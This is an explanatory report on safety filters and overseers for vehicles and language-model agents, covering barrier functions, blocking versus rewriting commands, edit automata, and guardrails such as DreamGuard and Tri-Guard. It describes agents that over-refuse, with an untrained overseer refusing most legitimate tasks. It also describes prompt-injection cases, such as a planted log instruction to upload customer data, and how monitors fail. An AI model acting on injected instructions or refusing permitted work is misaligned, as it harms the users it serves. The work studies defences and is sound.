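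| Time | Last resort: distance | Last resort: speed | Minimal modification: distance | Minimal modification: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4 m | 6 m/s | 4 m | 4 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 1 m | 0 m/s | 2 m | 2 m/s |
| 1 s | 1 m | 0 m/s | 1 m | 1 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 1 m | 0 m/s | 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s |

The name "minimal modification" is slightly misleading, because this rule changes the first proposal even though it was safe, while last-resort switching doesn't. The change is only the smallest that meets the barrier condition, and the designer decides how strict that condition is. With λ at 0.25, the vehicle could start at only 2 metres per second. With λ at 1, the filter would allow 6 metres per second and then cut the speed to 2, which brings the vehicle exactly to the wall.

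Minimal modification tends to intervene more often but more gently than switching to a fallback controller, as Oh and colleagues found when they compared the two with 83 drivers in their racing simulator. If the main controller keeps steering back towards the edge of the safe set, switching can also make control flip rapidly between it and the fallback, which Hobbs and colleagues say may wear out parts and make the ride unpleasant. Some filters avoid this by keeping the fallback in control until a separate condition is met, such as a clear path ahead.

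Last-resort switching suits machines whose operators need to work close to danger. The F-16 fighter has a filter called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It always performs this same manoeuvre on the F-16. Its designers ranked "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, since fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. To find out how long the system could wait, researchers had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Under the resulting standard, an automatic recovery should begin with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, by which time an alert pilot would already have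 acted.

### What the guarantee depends on

If a machine starts in the safe set and every executed action keeps it there, it will never fail. This holds whatever the controller proposes, even if the controller is broken or malicious. But the guarantee depends on the filter correctly predicting what each action will do.

The wall example assumed that the vehicle could stop instantly. Suppose its brakes can slow it by only 6 metres per second each second. Under last-resort switching, the vehicle is 1 metre from the wall and moving at 6 metres per second when the filter triggers the brakes. It needs 3 metres to stop, so it crashes. Under minimal modification, it is 2 metres away at 4 metres per second and needs only 1.3 metres. It stops in time by luck, because the filter used the same wrong model. With brakes half as strong, it would need 2.7 metres and would also crash.

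The usual remedy is to plan for the worst case. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) requires a model that covers everything the real machine and its surroundings might do, even if it also includes things that never happen. This makes the safe set smaller and leads to more unnecessary interventions. The filter also needs accurate information about the current state. If the navigation system on an F-16 failed, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so it does not act when a system it relies on has failed.

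Mistakes about the safe set can be just as harmful. Wang and colleagues tested several ways of computing it on a simulated car racing around a track that it had to stay on. They used the same driving controller and type of filter in every test, and ran 100 trials of each method. With an almost exact safe set, calculated on a grid, the car never crashed. With one hand-designed barrier function, which had a false-safe rate (how often unsafe states are classified as safe) of 25.5%, the car completed only 68 trials without a collision. Wang and colleagues note that this function accounted for the track's edges but not the limits on speed and turning, so it left out part of the failure set.

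Another method had a false-safe rate of only 2.4%, but the car still crashed in 27 trials. The researchers suspect that the errors came from smoothing the function so that the filter could use it. A neural network never classified an unsafe state as safe, but it had a false-unsafe rate of 36.8%. The car didn't crash with this filter and got further around the track than with any other, so excessive caution did little to hinder it on this task.

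Engineers can often give only a statistical guarantee for a learned safe set. In a second racing test, Wang and colleagues simulated the car for two seconds from each of a million starting states and shrank the learned safe sets until they were almost certain that at most 1% of the remaining states were unsafe. The reduced sets covered between 21% and 51% of the drivable states, depending on the method.

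A filter can also find the nearest safe action only if some action satisfies all its constraints. A single valid barrier function guarantees this by definition, but several together may not. If the vehicle is 2 metres from the wall, the barrier condition limits it to 2 metres per second. Suppose a truck is closing in from behind and a second barrier requires at least 3 metres per second to stay clear of it. No speed meets both conditions, so there is no nearest safe action. A filter that edits actions therefore still needs a fallback. Krasowski and colleagues describe filters that keep the last plan they proved safe and follow it whenever they cannot find a new one.

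### What changes when the action is a command

A failure set for a software agent can describe results instead of forbidden text. Pandya and colleagues give the example of a shopping assistant that fails if the user's bank balance drops below their monthly cost of living. In the full-disk example, failure could mean that the company can no longer restore its customer database. This is better than a rule against deleting backup files, because that rule would still let the agent delete the key needed to decrypt them.

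The safe set also applies to a server, but a server can go from completely safe to failed in one command, such as deleting the only backup. The vehicle moves towards the wall a few metres at a time, so a filter that runs often enough can watch the current value of *V* and act when it nears zero. On a server, the overseer has to check the predicted next state before every command, and it can't rely on the barrier condition to slow the agent down gradually.

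Last-resort switching still works in this setting as long as the overseer has a good monitor and a safe fallback. The guardrail that Pandya and colleagues built uses this approach. Minimal modification also needs a measure of distance between actions. This measure is obvious for speeds, but Krasowski and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to define when actions are discrete. They call minimal modification "action projection" and benchmark it against replacing actions and against offering only safe ones.

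The simplest way to measure how close two actions are is edit distance, the number of characters that have to be added, removed or changed to turn one into the other. Suppose the archive folder contains the folders "logs" and "backups", and the agent proposes `rm -rf archive`, which would delete everything.

| Alternative command | Edit distance | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf archive/*` | 2 | Deletes the logs and the backups |
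| `rm -rf archive/logs` | 5 | Deletes only the logs |
| `gzip -r archive` | 5 | Compresses all the files and loses no data |

The monitor would reject the first alternative, although it is closest to the original. Edit distance measures spelling, so the other two are equally close even though one permanently removes years of logs and the other removes nothing.

An overseer can also keep the action and narrow its permissions. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes an overseer with 37 rules for suggesting safer versions of risky commands. If an agent proposes `chmod 777`, which lets every user of a computer read, change and run a file, the overseer suggests `chmod 755`, which lets only the owner change it. "Nearest" has a clear meaning here because the new permissions are a subset of the old ones. In the full-disk example, the overseer could run the agent's command from an account that is allowed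 to delete logs but not backups. However, the remaining permissions can still be unsafe. If the file contains passwords, `chmod 755` still lets every user read them.

The overseer could also reduce the scope of the action, so that it affects fewer files or spends less money. Sankar and colleagues' policy checker includes a search for such repairs. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, the search can reduce the amount to 40. It tries a limited list of changes and accepts one only if it can prove that the policy allows the new call. In a test on recorded calls, it repaired 88 of the 252 that the overseer had denied because of a wrong value, typically in about 2 milliseconds. The search is not yet connected to the live overseer.

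Besides distance, Sankar and colleagues require each repair to pass a separate test of whether it preserves the user's intent. The cut from 70 to 40 passes only if the task allows a smaller amount. That might work for boxes of paper, since the agent can buy fewer, but not for a plane ticket.

Reducing the scope as little as possible can also produce strange results. Suppose the folder holds thirty backups and the failure set covers only the loss of all of them. The safe command closest in scope to "delete everything" then deletes the logs and twenty-nine backups, which no administrator would choose. The vehicle has a similar problem when λ is 1 and the filter lets it drive up to the wall. Engineers can add a safety margin in front of a wall, but an overseer of software needs to know which backups matter.

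The most meaningful measure would compare outcomes. Suppose deleting the whole archive would free 100 gigabytes, deleting the logs would free 80 and compressing everything would free 50. Deleting the logs is closest to the proposal in space freed. But if the administrator needs only 30 gigabytes, compression frees enough space without losing any data. Comparing outcomes therefore requires knowing which results the administrator cares about, and the proposed command doesn't contain that information.

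The overseer must also be able to predict the outcomes, which can be difficult for commands that can do almost anything. Sankar and colleagues' system blocks general shell commands, the text commands that control a computer, because it cannot model their effects. In one of their tests, which exposed agents to attacks, 13% of the blocked calls used tools whose effects the system could not model.

Two microwave examples show how a small edit can keep or lose the purpose of an action. In *Human-AI Safety* (2024), a safety filter changes an AI system's advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl, so the user can still heat the food. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) instructs a model to revise dangerous plans, using the example of an agent about to heat an electronic device in a microwave. In the revised plan, the agent puts the device on a table, which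 is safe but no longer heats anything. A measure that counted shared objects or words could rate both edits as close to the original.

### When closeness is worth keeping

Staying close to a wheelchair user's command usually means staying close to their intent, and a simple model shows why. Suppose the user's command *u*ₚ differs from the action *a* they intend only because their hand shakes, and small errors are more common than large ones. If the errors follow a bell curve of variance *s*², and the user was equally likely beforehand to want any action, then

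*p*(*a* | *u*ₚ) ∝ exp(−(*a* − *u*ₚ)² / 2*s*²)

This probability falls as *a* moves away from *u*ₚ, so the safe action nearest to the command is the safe action the user most probably intended.

The argument fails if the command does not reflect what the person wants. When the F-16 pilot was unconscious, the position of the stick did not show where he wanted to fly. Auto GCAS ignored his input, and the pull-up nearest to it would have been no better than any other.

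An agent's proposal usually falls between these cases. It may contain useful facts about the server, such as which folder is largest, along with a mistake about the task. If the agent has misunderstood which server to clean up, a command edited to delete only the logs will still delete them from the wrong server.

The problem is worst when the proposal comes from an attacker. Suppose an outsider has planted an instruction in a log file for the agent to upload the archive to a certain address before deleting it. The company's policy forbids sending out customers' names and card numbers. The smallest edit that satisfies this policy removes the names and card numbers and lets the agent upload everything else. The attacker still gets the customers' orders, addresses and phone numbers, although the administrator only asked for more disk space and never wanted an upload.

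An overseer that starts from the administrator's instruction would drop the upload, because uploading does nothing to free disk space. Sun and colleagues take this approach when an overseer flags an agent's action. If the action is recoverable, they instruct the agent to propose a new one that closes the gap between the flagged action and the user's legitimate goal. The overseer then checks the new action too. It can still use what the agent has learned about the server, such as the location and size of the logs, once it has confirmed those facts itself.

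## Blocking, and when stopping is unsafe

When an overseer blocks an action, nothing runs in its place. This works well if the situation won't get worse in the meantime, the overseer can actually ensure that nothing happens, and the principal loses little. In the full-disk example, a block meets all three conditions if the server has enough free space for another week. If the disk will be full in ten minutes and the customer database will crash when it can't write, a block saves the backups but doesn't prevent the crash.

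### When doing nothing works

| Situation | Safe? | Available? | Cheap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email not yet sent | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| A half-finished database migration | No, programs may look for data in the wrong place | Yes | No |
| A purchase with a deadline | Yes | Yes | No, the buyer may miss the offer |
| A moving car | No | No, the car keeps moving | No |

Blocking an email usually does no harm, because the agent can send it later. But delaying a purchase that has a deadline can have the same effect as refusing it. If a sale ends at midnight and the reviewer doesn't look at the request until morning, the buyer has lost the offer.

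Suppose an agent migrating a database has moved the customers' addresses to a new table, and its next step is to point the company's website at that table. If the overseer blocks this step, the website keeps reading from the old table, which no longer holds the addresses. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) therefore treats a whole task as one unit. If the task doesn't meet its conditions, the system has to undo the intermediate steps or compensate for them.

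An agent's past actions can't always be undone. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then emails a confirmation. The flight is refundable and the hotel charges a cancellation fee, but nobody can unsend the email.

If the overseer blocks a moving car's steering command, the car keeps going in the direction it was already heading. To stop the car, the overseer has to choose a new action, such as braking, which may be the wrong one if a truck is close behind.

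A stationary car can be a hazard too. On December 20, 2025, a power outage knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a confirmation check before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requested checks at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has since documented driverless cars blocking the paths of ambulances and firefighters.

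Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park. This was a fallback policy, because each car had to find a suitable place and drive there.

A block also comes too late if the harm has already begun. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tries to update software and accidentally triggers an attack that adds the computer to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Blocking the agent's next action would leave the computer in the botnet until someone took further steps to remove it.

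### Detecting danger in time

Pandya and colleagues argue that agent safety is a sequential problem. Existing guardrails mostly evaluate an action's wording or immediate effect, but harm often builds up over several actions. An overseer should therefore check whether a proposed action keeps the agent in the safe set. If it doesn't, the overseer needs a better option than refusing.

Their driving simulation shows how much the timing matters. A car travels at a constant 10 metres per second, and a language model chooses every half second whether to steer left, right or straight ahead. The car's tightest turn has a radius of 12 metres, and the obstacles are circles with a radius of 10 metres. Suppose the car is heading for the middle of an obstacle. If we ignore the edges of the road and treat the turn as a smooth arc, we can calculate the following results.

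| Distance to the obstacle's edge | If the car goes straight for one more step | If the car turns as hard as it can now |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | No collision yet | Clears the obstacle by about 3 m |
| 7 m | No collision yet | Hits the obstacle |
| 2 m | Collision | Hits the obstacle |

A monitor that checks only the next step would first flag a problem 2 metres from the obstacle, when the car can no longer avoid it. To prevent the crash, the monitor would have to flag going straight at 12 metres, even though that would not cause a collision for more than a second.

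An overseer also has to step in earlier when its fallback policy is weaker. If the fallback could only make turns with a radius of 20 metres, stepping in at 12 metres would be too late.

### Training the monitor and the fallback together

Pandya and colleagues therefore trained one model to serve as both monitor and fallback. It gives each possible action a safety score:

*Q*(state, action) = (1 − γ) × margin + γ × the smaller of (margin, best next *Q*)

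The margin is again the distance to failure, here to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and "best next *Q*" is the highest score available in the next state. The constant γ was 0.99 in training, where a value just below 1 helps the learning converge. The formula is easier to follow with γ at exactly 1, because the score is then *V*, the safety value from the previous section, for the state that the action leads to.

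When the car is 12 metres from the obstacle, turning hard scores about 3 because the car clears the obstacle by about 3 metres. Going straight scores about −1 because even the hardest turn half a second later would take the car about a metre into the obstacle. The monitor and the fallback policy both use these scores, so the monitor's warnings account for what the fallback can still achieve.

The model was a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, which is small for a language model. It received a text description of the car's position and surroundings, chose an action, and learned from what happened in the simulator, so nobody had to label actions as dangerous. For the driving tasks, the researchers also made the score depend on reaching the goal, because otherwise a car that drove in circles forever would have counted as perfectly safe.

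### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In the first experiment, the guardrail drove the car by itself past two obstacles to the end of a track. Pandya and colleagues compared it with other models and with a reference filter that received the car's exact state as numbers instead of a text description.

| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference filter | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Pandya and colleagues' guardrail | 77.3% | 18.8% |
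| Policy trained on a language model's judgement of each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The guardrail came fairly close to the reference filter, so a text description contained most of the information it needed. The comparison with the GPT models is less informative because those models had no training on this task, GPT-5 ran at its lowest reasoning setting, and newer models may do much better.

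The guardrail's monitor wrongly rejected only about 1% of the actions from which the best available policy could still have avoided failure. But it overestimated its own fallback, accepting as safe 44% of the actions after which that fallback went on to fail (a true negative rate of 0.56). An overseer with this fault intervenes too late for its fallback to prevent failure.

The second experiment used an online shopping cart with up to ten items and a budget of $50. The guardrail could remove at most five items before checkout. If it refused to act, the order went through over budget. It also had to plan ahead, since removing cheap items used up the removals it needed for expensive ones. One of the untrained Llama models made the mistake of removing cheap items.

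The guardrail kept the cart within budget for seven of only eight starting carts (87.5%), the same as GPT-4o. The untrained Llama models did so for four or five (50% to 62.5%), so the guardrail beat the best of them by two carts.

A block would have worked here if the overseer had controlled the checkout. The overseer could have refused any order above $50, and the user would have lost only that order. The experiment excluded this option by design.

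In the third experiment, the guardrail advised a driver instead of steering, and did so only when the driver's intended action seemed dangerous. The driver was another language model, and the researchers tested two versions of it. One had no special instructions. The other was told to follow advice only if it sounded especially urgent, and otherwise to do the opposite.

| Simulated driver | Reached the goal without advice | Reached the goal with advice | Share of steps with advice |
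|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 44.9% | 64.2% | 62.1% |
| Follows only urgent advice | 26.4% | 41.6% | 72.4% |

The guardrail adapted its wording to the driver. For the one that wanted urgency, it stressed the danger of the obstacle and put the recommended action in capitals. But the researchers had given the guardrail the correct steering direction, so the experiment tested whether it could persuade the driver, not whether it could find the right action. No human drivers took part, and real people might start to ignore a system that gives urgent advice at most steps.

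### Why stopping had the lowest failure rate

Pandya and colleagues also used their guardrail to oversee three other Llama models as they drove the car. The guardrail took over only when its monitor predicted failure. The researchers compared the guardrail with a monitor modelled on LlamaGuard, a safety classifier from Meta. They trained this second monitor on 200,000 driving examples, each labelled with whether the next step led to failure. It had no fallback, so it ended the simulation whenever it detected danger.

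This monitor produced the lowest failure rate, but the driving models reached the goal no more often than without a guardrail. Suppose a model reaches the goal in 30 runs out of 100 and crashes in the other 70. A monitor that ends each of those 70 runs just before the crash cuts the failures to 0, but the model still reaches the goal only 30 times. Pandya and colleagues describe this as cheating, because a real car would not vanish from the road when its overseer detected danger.

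The comparison is unfair to stopping because the simulated car travels at a constant speed and has no brakes, whereas a real overseer could slow the car down. A fairer test would include brakes that need time and distance to work. These might have prevented some crashes, though the stopped car would still not have reached the goal.

The researchers then gave the LlamaGuard-style monitor a policy that could steer the car out of danger. One version, trained on the reference filter's choices, reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way. Yet adding it to the monitor barely improved the success rate, because the monitor had learned to look only one step ahead. In the earlier example, the monitor would hand over control 2 metres from the obstacle, too late for any driver to avoid a collision. Pandya and colleagues' own guardrail took over sooner and had the highest success rate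 with all three driving models.

Building such a guardrail for office software would be harder because training requires a simulator that reliably shows when an action leads to failure. A driving simulator only has to detect collisions, but a simulated company server would have to show that deleting a certain folder makes the customer database impossible to restore. The guardrail also learns one fixed safety rule and has no built-in way to adapt to a user who defines failure differently. Training it for the shopping task took 150 hours on one graphics card. It also comes with no formal guarantee of safety.

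### The case for blocking

A block adds no new action, so its designer only has to establish that doing nothing is acceptable. The designer of a fallback has to predict what it will do in every situation where it might take over. In the full-disk example, anyone can confirm that a blocked deletion deleted nothing. If the overseer empties the temporary-files folder instead, someone has to check that no running program needs those files.

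New actions can also drop protections that applied to the original plan. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) examines what happens when a protection service fails while an agent is working. The agent may finish the task another way, without the protection. Suppose an agent has to send a customer list through a tool that removes card numbers, and the tool crashes. If the agent attaches the original file instead, it completes the task but exposes the card numbers. The paper proposes carrying the security requirements over to the new plan and checking them again before any sensitive step.

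Current agents are also poor at restoring an earlier state. Bang, Park and colleagues tested this in *Lost in Recovery* (2026), using ordinary computer tasks in Linux and Windows. They took runs in which an agent had succeeded, pushed the agent off course partway through, and let it continue. To check whether the agent had returned to the earlier state, they compared the screens and replayed the rest of the successful run. If the replay no longer completed the task, the state was still wrong, even if the screen looked right.

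The strongest open model restored the earlier state in less than 1% of cases on average. Explicitly telling agents to return to a particular state raised their recovery rate by about 18 percentage points on average, but even the best agents often failed. In one case, a terminal window covered the screen after the attempted recovery, and the agent carried on as if the font menu were still open.

Bang and colleagues also measured whether recovery attempts helped agents finish their tasks. The success rate rose slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 70.3% to 71.8%, and fell for EvoCUA-32B, a model trained specifically to operate computers, from 54.9% to 51.6%. These differences could partly be due to chance, since there were only two runs per setting. Still, an overseer should not assume that an agent can repair its own mistakes.

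The case for blocking is strongest when the proposed action would do irreversible harm and waiting would not. Deleting the only backups to free disk space is one example, and the risk would be justified only if the full disk threatened something very valuable. Blocking also does not have to end the task, because the overseer can return the action for revision, as the guardrail in *OSGuard* does.

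### Making a block safe in advance

Designers can also arrange a task so that stopping it partway doesn't leave some of its effects in place. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds an agent's external effects, such as messages, until it has checked the task as a whole, and then releases or discards them. If an overseer blocks the task at any point before the release, nobody outside receives anything.

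Mohammadi and colleagues treat reversible and irreversible actions differently. Their system makes reversible bookings immediately and cancels them if the task fails. It holds irreversible actions, such as emails, until the whole task is ready. In the holiday example, the traveller gets no confirmation email until the bookings have gone through.

The test used 500 emails that should never have gone out, for instance because an earlier step had failed or a final check had rejected the task. A system that tried to undo the effects afterwards let 400 of them through. The system that held emails let none through, and it still delivered all 500 in a separate set that should have gone out. Two other methods that held emails did equally well.

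The result depends on correct labels. In a test with deliberately mislabeled irreversible emails, 300 of the 500 were sent. Holding actions also can't guarantee that two irreversible ones happen together. If a system releases a payment and then fails to send the matching order, it can only report the failure.

The agent must also be able to continue without the real result. Mohammadi and colleagues' system notifies the agent that an email is queued. That is enough if the agent only has to send a confirmation, but not if its next step depends on the recipient's reply.

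### Stopping early

Another option is to stop the agent while doing nothing is still safe. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can let an action pass, hold it or block it. Suppose an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and creates a public link to it. Each step could be routine, but together they publish a confidential document.

DreamGuard keeps a running summary of the agent's actions and predicts the situation that the next action would produce. It uses this prediction to estimate both the immediate danger and the accumulated risk. It blocks an action if the immediate danger is high, and holds it if the combined evidence passes a separate threshold. Lin and colleagues trained it to detect early signs by labelling the steps that lead up to a dangerous action. They labelled the step just before the danger 1, the one before that about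 0.5, and the one before that about 0.3.

On a benchmark of risks that build up gradually, DreamGuard intervened before the first dangerous action in 96.3% of the unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps ahead. On ASSE-Security, which contains mostly immediate dangers, it did so in only 34.8%, partly because many of those tasks look harmless until the dangerous action itself. In such cases DreamGuard can still block the action, but it gives no advance warning.

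Lin and colleagues also ran DreamGuard live alongside an agent on 100 cases. Of the 48 unsafe cases, 35 ended safely, compared with 9 without a guardrail. The agent completed 47 of the 52 harmless tasks, compared with 49 without a guardrail. Blocking therefore had little downside in this test, but the tools were simulated, so stopping could not leave a real customer waiting for an order or a real database half-migrated.

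Across four benchmarks, DreamGuard interrupted between 3.7% and 29.4% of the safe runs, with the lowest rate on the benchmark that had supplied its training data. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) warn in *SAFETY SENTRY* that frequent interruptions train users to dismiss even the most consequential alerts. DreamGuard doesn't propose a safe alternative when it stops an action, and Lin and colleagues suggest that revising the action instead could reduce the disruption.

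## Rewriting a command or sending it back

An overseer that wants an agent to act differently can edit the agent's command or return it to the agent for revision. In the full-disk example, the server may run `rm -rf archive/logs` either way, but the overseer writes that command in the first case and the agent writes it in the second.

The theory of rewriting commands goes back to about 2000. The evidence for sending them back is mostly experimental, and most of it dates from 2026.

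### What an overseer can enforce by editing

Runtime enforcement is the study of programs that watch another program's actions and step in when it is about to break a rule. The computer scientist Fred Schneider made the first significant attempt to define which rules such an overseer can enforce. His overseer sits between an untrusted program and the computer, checks each action before it runs, and can consider everything the program has done so far. But its only response to a forbidden action is to end the program.

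*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) gives the overseer more powers. An automaton is an abstract machine that reads its input one item at a time and keeps track of what it has read by moving between states. The paper compares four kinds, the first of which closely resembles Schneider's overseer.

| Overseer | What it can do besides letting an action through |
|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | End the program |
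| Suppression automaton | End the program, or drop single actions and let the program continue |
| Insertion automaton | End the program, or add actions of its own |
| Edit automaton | All of these |

Ligatti and colleagues hold every overseer to two standards, soundness and transparency. An overseer is sound if everything it outputs obeys the rule. It is transparent if it preserves the meaning of what a program does whenever the program already obeys the rule. An overseer that drops every action is sound but not transparent. Transparency still allows changes that don't affect meaning, such as closing a file once instead of twice or opening two files in a different order.

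Which rules an overseer can enforce depends largely on whether later actions can repair a violation. If an agent emails out customers' card numbers, nothing it does afterwards can undo the leak. Computer scientists call the rule against this a safety property, because once a run has broken it, every continuation breaks it too. A truncation automaton can enforce safety properties and very few other rules.

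Suppressing actions and inserting them each let an overseer enforce some additional rules. Suppose users must log in with a password, and a guest login followed by a password login has the same effect as the password login alone. A suppression automaton can drop the guest login without knowing what comes next, because dropping it changes nothing if the password login follows. Ligatti and colleagues illustrate insertion with the San Francisco cable car, where passengers must show a ticket before or after boarding and may show it twice. If a passenger boards without having shown a ticket, the overseer can insert that step, which does no harm if the passenger shows the ticket later.

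### Holding a payment until its approval arrives

An overseer needs both powers to enforce some rules. Suppose a company requires a manager to approve the exact amount of every payment, either before or after the payment is made. A payment without an approval breaks the rule until the approval arrives. The overseer sees both the agent's payments and the manager's approvals as they arrive. The agent asks to pay a supplier $500, and the manager has not yet approved it.

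| Overseer | What it can do about the payment |
|---|---|
| Truncation | If it lets the payment through, the approval may never come. If it ends the program, the approval may have been on its way. |
| Suppression | It can drop the payment, but it can't bring the payment back when the approval comes. |
| Insertion | It can't hold the payment while it waits. If it added an approval of its own, that would duplicate the manager's, besides being a forgery. |
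| Edit | It drops the payment, remembers the amount, and inserts the payment when the approval comes. |

With an edit automaton, the run might go like this:

| What arrives | Payment on hold | What runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent looks up the invoice | None | The lookup |
| Agent pays $500 | $500 | Nothing |
| Agent reads its calendar | $500 | The calendar request |
| Manager approves $500 | None | The approval, then the payment |

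The payment goes out only if the approval arrives. Ligatti and colleagues work through a similar case, in which a customer at a market takes apples and has to pay for them. Mohammadi and colleagues built a system that holds back emails in the same way.

The overseer can let the agent read its calendar in the meantime because the order of those two actions makes no difference. If the agent checked the company's bank balance instead, it would see $500 more than it expected. The overseer would have to hold that request too, or accept that it had changed the meaning of the run.

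An edit automaton can hold back every action until the whole sequence so far is valid, then release the held actions. This lets it enforce any computer-checkable rule about single runs, provided that doing nothing obeys the rule and every run eventually ends. If a run breaks the rule and never recovers, the automaton releases only the longest valid beginning of the run.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, extended the analysis to programs that may run forever. For these programs, an edit automaton can enforce what they call renewal properties, plus a few unusual cases. An endless run satisfies a renewal property if and only if it reaches, infinitely many times, a point at which everything so far is valid. All safety properties are renewal properties.

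The payment rule isn't one, because the agent might always request the next payment before the manager has approved the last. The manager eventually approves every payment, but at least one is always awaiting approval, so an overseer that has to keep the original order can never release anything. If the order of payments doesn't matter, the overseer can avoid this problem by tracking each payment separately.

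An overseer of this kind cannot enforce a rule that compares different runs, such as a rule that an agent's emails must not depend on the contents of a salary file. To check this, the overseer would need to know what the agent would have written if the file had been different.

### Agents that wait for each result

An overseer can hold an action back only if the agent can continue without the action's result. For programs that can't, Ligatti and colleagues define a stricter standard called precise enforcement, which requires the overseer to let each action of a valid run through before it considers the next one. Under this standard, if the program may attempt any action in any order, all four kinds of overseer, including the kind that can edit, can enforce exactly the same rules, the safety properties.

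Many language-model agents work this way, reading the result of one tool call before they write the next. In the 2005 paper's example, an overseer can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, watch what the program does with it, and then decide that the email should have stayed unsent. An overseer also can't insert some actions, for instance because they require a secret key that it doesn't have.

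Editing can produce better results than blocking even when it can't enforce more rules. For example, a rule might require an agent to back up a folder before deleting it. This is a safety property because a deleted folder can no longer be backed up. A truncation automaton enforces the rule by ending the program if the agent tries to delete the folder without a backup. An insertion automaton makes the backup first, then lets the deletion go ahead. Both are sound and transparent, but only the insertion automaton frees disk space.

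Transparency applies only to runs that already obey the rule. If the agent breaks the rule, the overseer can substitute any legal action, however useless, or no action at all, and still satisfy the definitions. A proof of soundness therefore shows only that the substitute is permissible. To make it useful as well, whoever writes the substitute has to know what the task requires.

### Tools that let a reviewer edit

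Several toolkits for building agents leave this choice to a human reviewer. In LangChain, a reviewer can approve, edit or reject a tool call, or "respond" by answering in the tool's place. The last option is meant for tools that ask the user a question. The manual warns against using it to refuse an action, because the agent receives the message as a successful result. If a reviewer refused a deletion this way, the agent might carry on as if the files were gone.

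A reviewer who edits a call can change its arguments and, according to LangChain's reference pages, even the name of the tool, so an "edit" can replace the whole call. By default, LangChain adds a note to the result to inform the model that a reviewer replaced its call.

Anthropic's toolkit for building agents on Claude gives the reviewer similar options. The reviewer can approve a call, approve it with changes, such as an added constraint, or reject it with a reason. They can also block it and suggest what the user would prefer, or send entirely new instructions. Letta, another agent platform, also lets an application edit a call before it runs.

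The software that handles reviews can also introduce errors. LangChain lets developers set a condition for which calls need review, and it tests the condition again when the agent resumes. If the call no longer meets the condition, LangChain runs the tool and ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection. LangChain also has a mode in which reviewers answer each call separately. If they send several answers together and one is invalid, the other tools can run while their calls still show as pending. If a reviewer then answers those calls again, the tools run twice, which could duplicate a payment.

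### Asking the agent for a new plan

Sun and colleagues built the second method into a system called TRIAD. Before each tool call, the agent writes a sentence or two about why it needs the tool. A small language model named Tri-Guard reads this explanation, the proposed call, the user's request, the history and the list of available tools. It then writes a short analysis covering what the user wants, how the agent is reasoning, what the call would do and whether that serves the user's goal, and whether earlier tool results contained suspicious instructions.

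The analysis ends in one of three decisions. "Proceed" runs the call. "Update" sends the analysis back to the agent, which writes a new call for Tri-Guard to check. "Refuse" has the agent explain in plain text why it can't help, and ends the task. The agent can revise a call up to three times. In the published algorithm, the third revision comes after the last check, so that revision never runs and the task ends.

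To train Tri-Guard, Sun and colleagues collected 5,288 tasks and had agents carry them out. Some tasks were harmless, some were openly harmful, and some were harmless but came with an injected instruction. If the agent had stuck to a harmless task, the right decision was "proceed". If it had followed an injected instruction, the right decision was "update", because the user still had a legitimate goal. Openly harmful tasks called for "refuse". GPT-5.4 wrote an analysis of each run, and the researchers threw out the analyses that reached the wrong decision. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on the rest.

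The main test combined 51 ordinary tasks with 40 attackers' instructions, which gave 2,040 cases, and worded each attack in two ways. Four models took turns as the agent: Qwen3-32B, Kimi-2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. An attack succeeded if the agent used the attacker's tool at any point, even if it changed course afterwards. The user's task counted as complete only if the agent did all of it. These are the averages over the four agents:

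| Attacker's instruction | Overseer | Attack succeeded | User's task completed | Agent refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a tool's result | None | 69.0% | 41.5% | 3.6% |
| In a tool's result | Untrained Qwen3.5-9B | 5.4% | 26.5% | 53.2% |
| In a tool's result | Tri-Guard | 7.8% | 72.7% | 16.1% |
| In the user's request | None | 79.9% | 15.4% | 7.0% |
| In the user's request | Untrained Qwen3.5-9B | 5.6% | 26.3% | 60.7% |
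| In the user's request | Tri-Guard | 13.0% | 64.5% | 24.7% |

The untrained model worked in the same loop with the same three options, but it tended to choose "refuse" as soon as it saw a risk. When the attack came through a tool's result, agents completed fewer tasks with this overseer than with none. The option to ask for a revision therefore helps little if the overseer hasn't learned when to use it.

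Training also let more attacks through. Out of 1,000 tasks with an attack in a tool's result, Tri-Guard would save about 460 more tasks than the untrained model and allow 24 more attacks. With the attack in the user's request, it would save about 380 more tasks and allow 75 more attacks. That may be a good trade if the attacks only waste time, but not if each one could empty a bank account.

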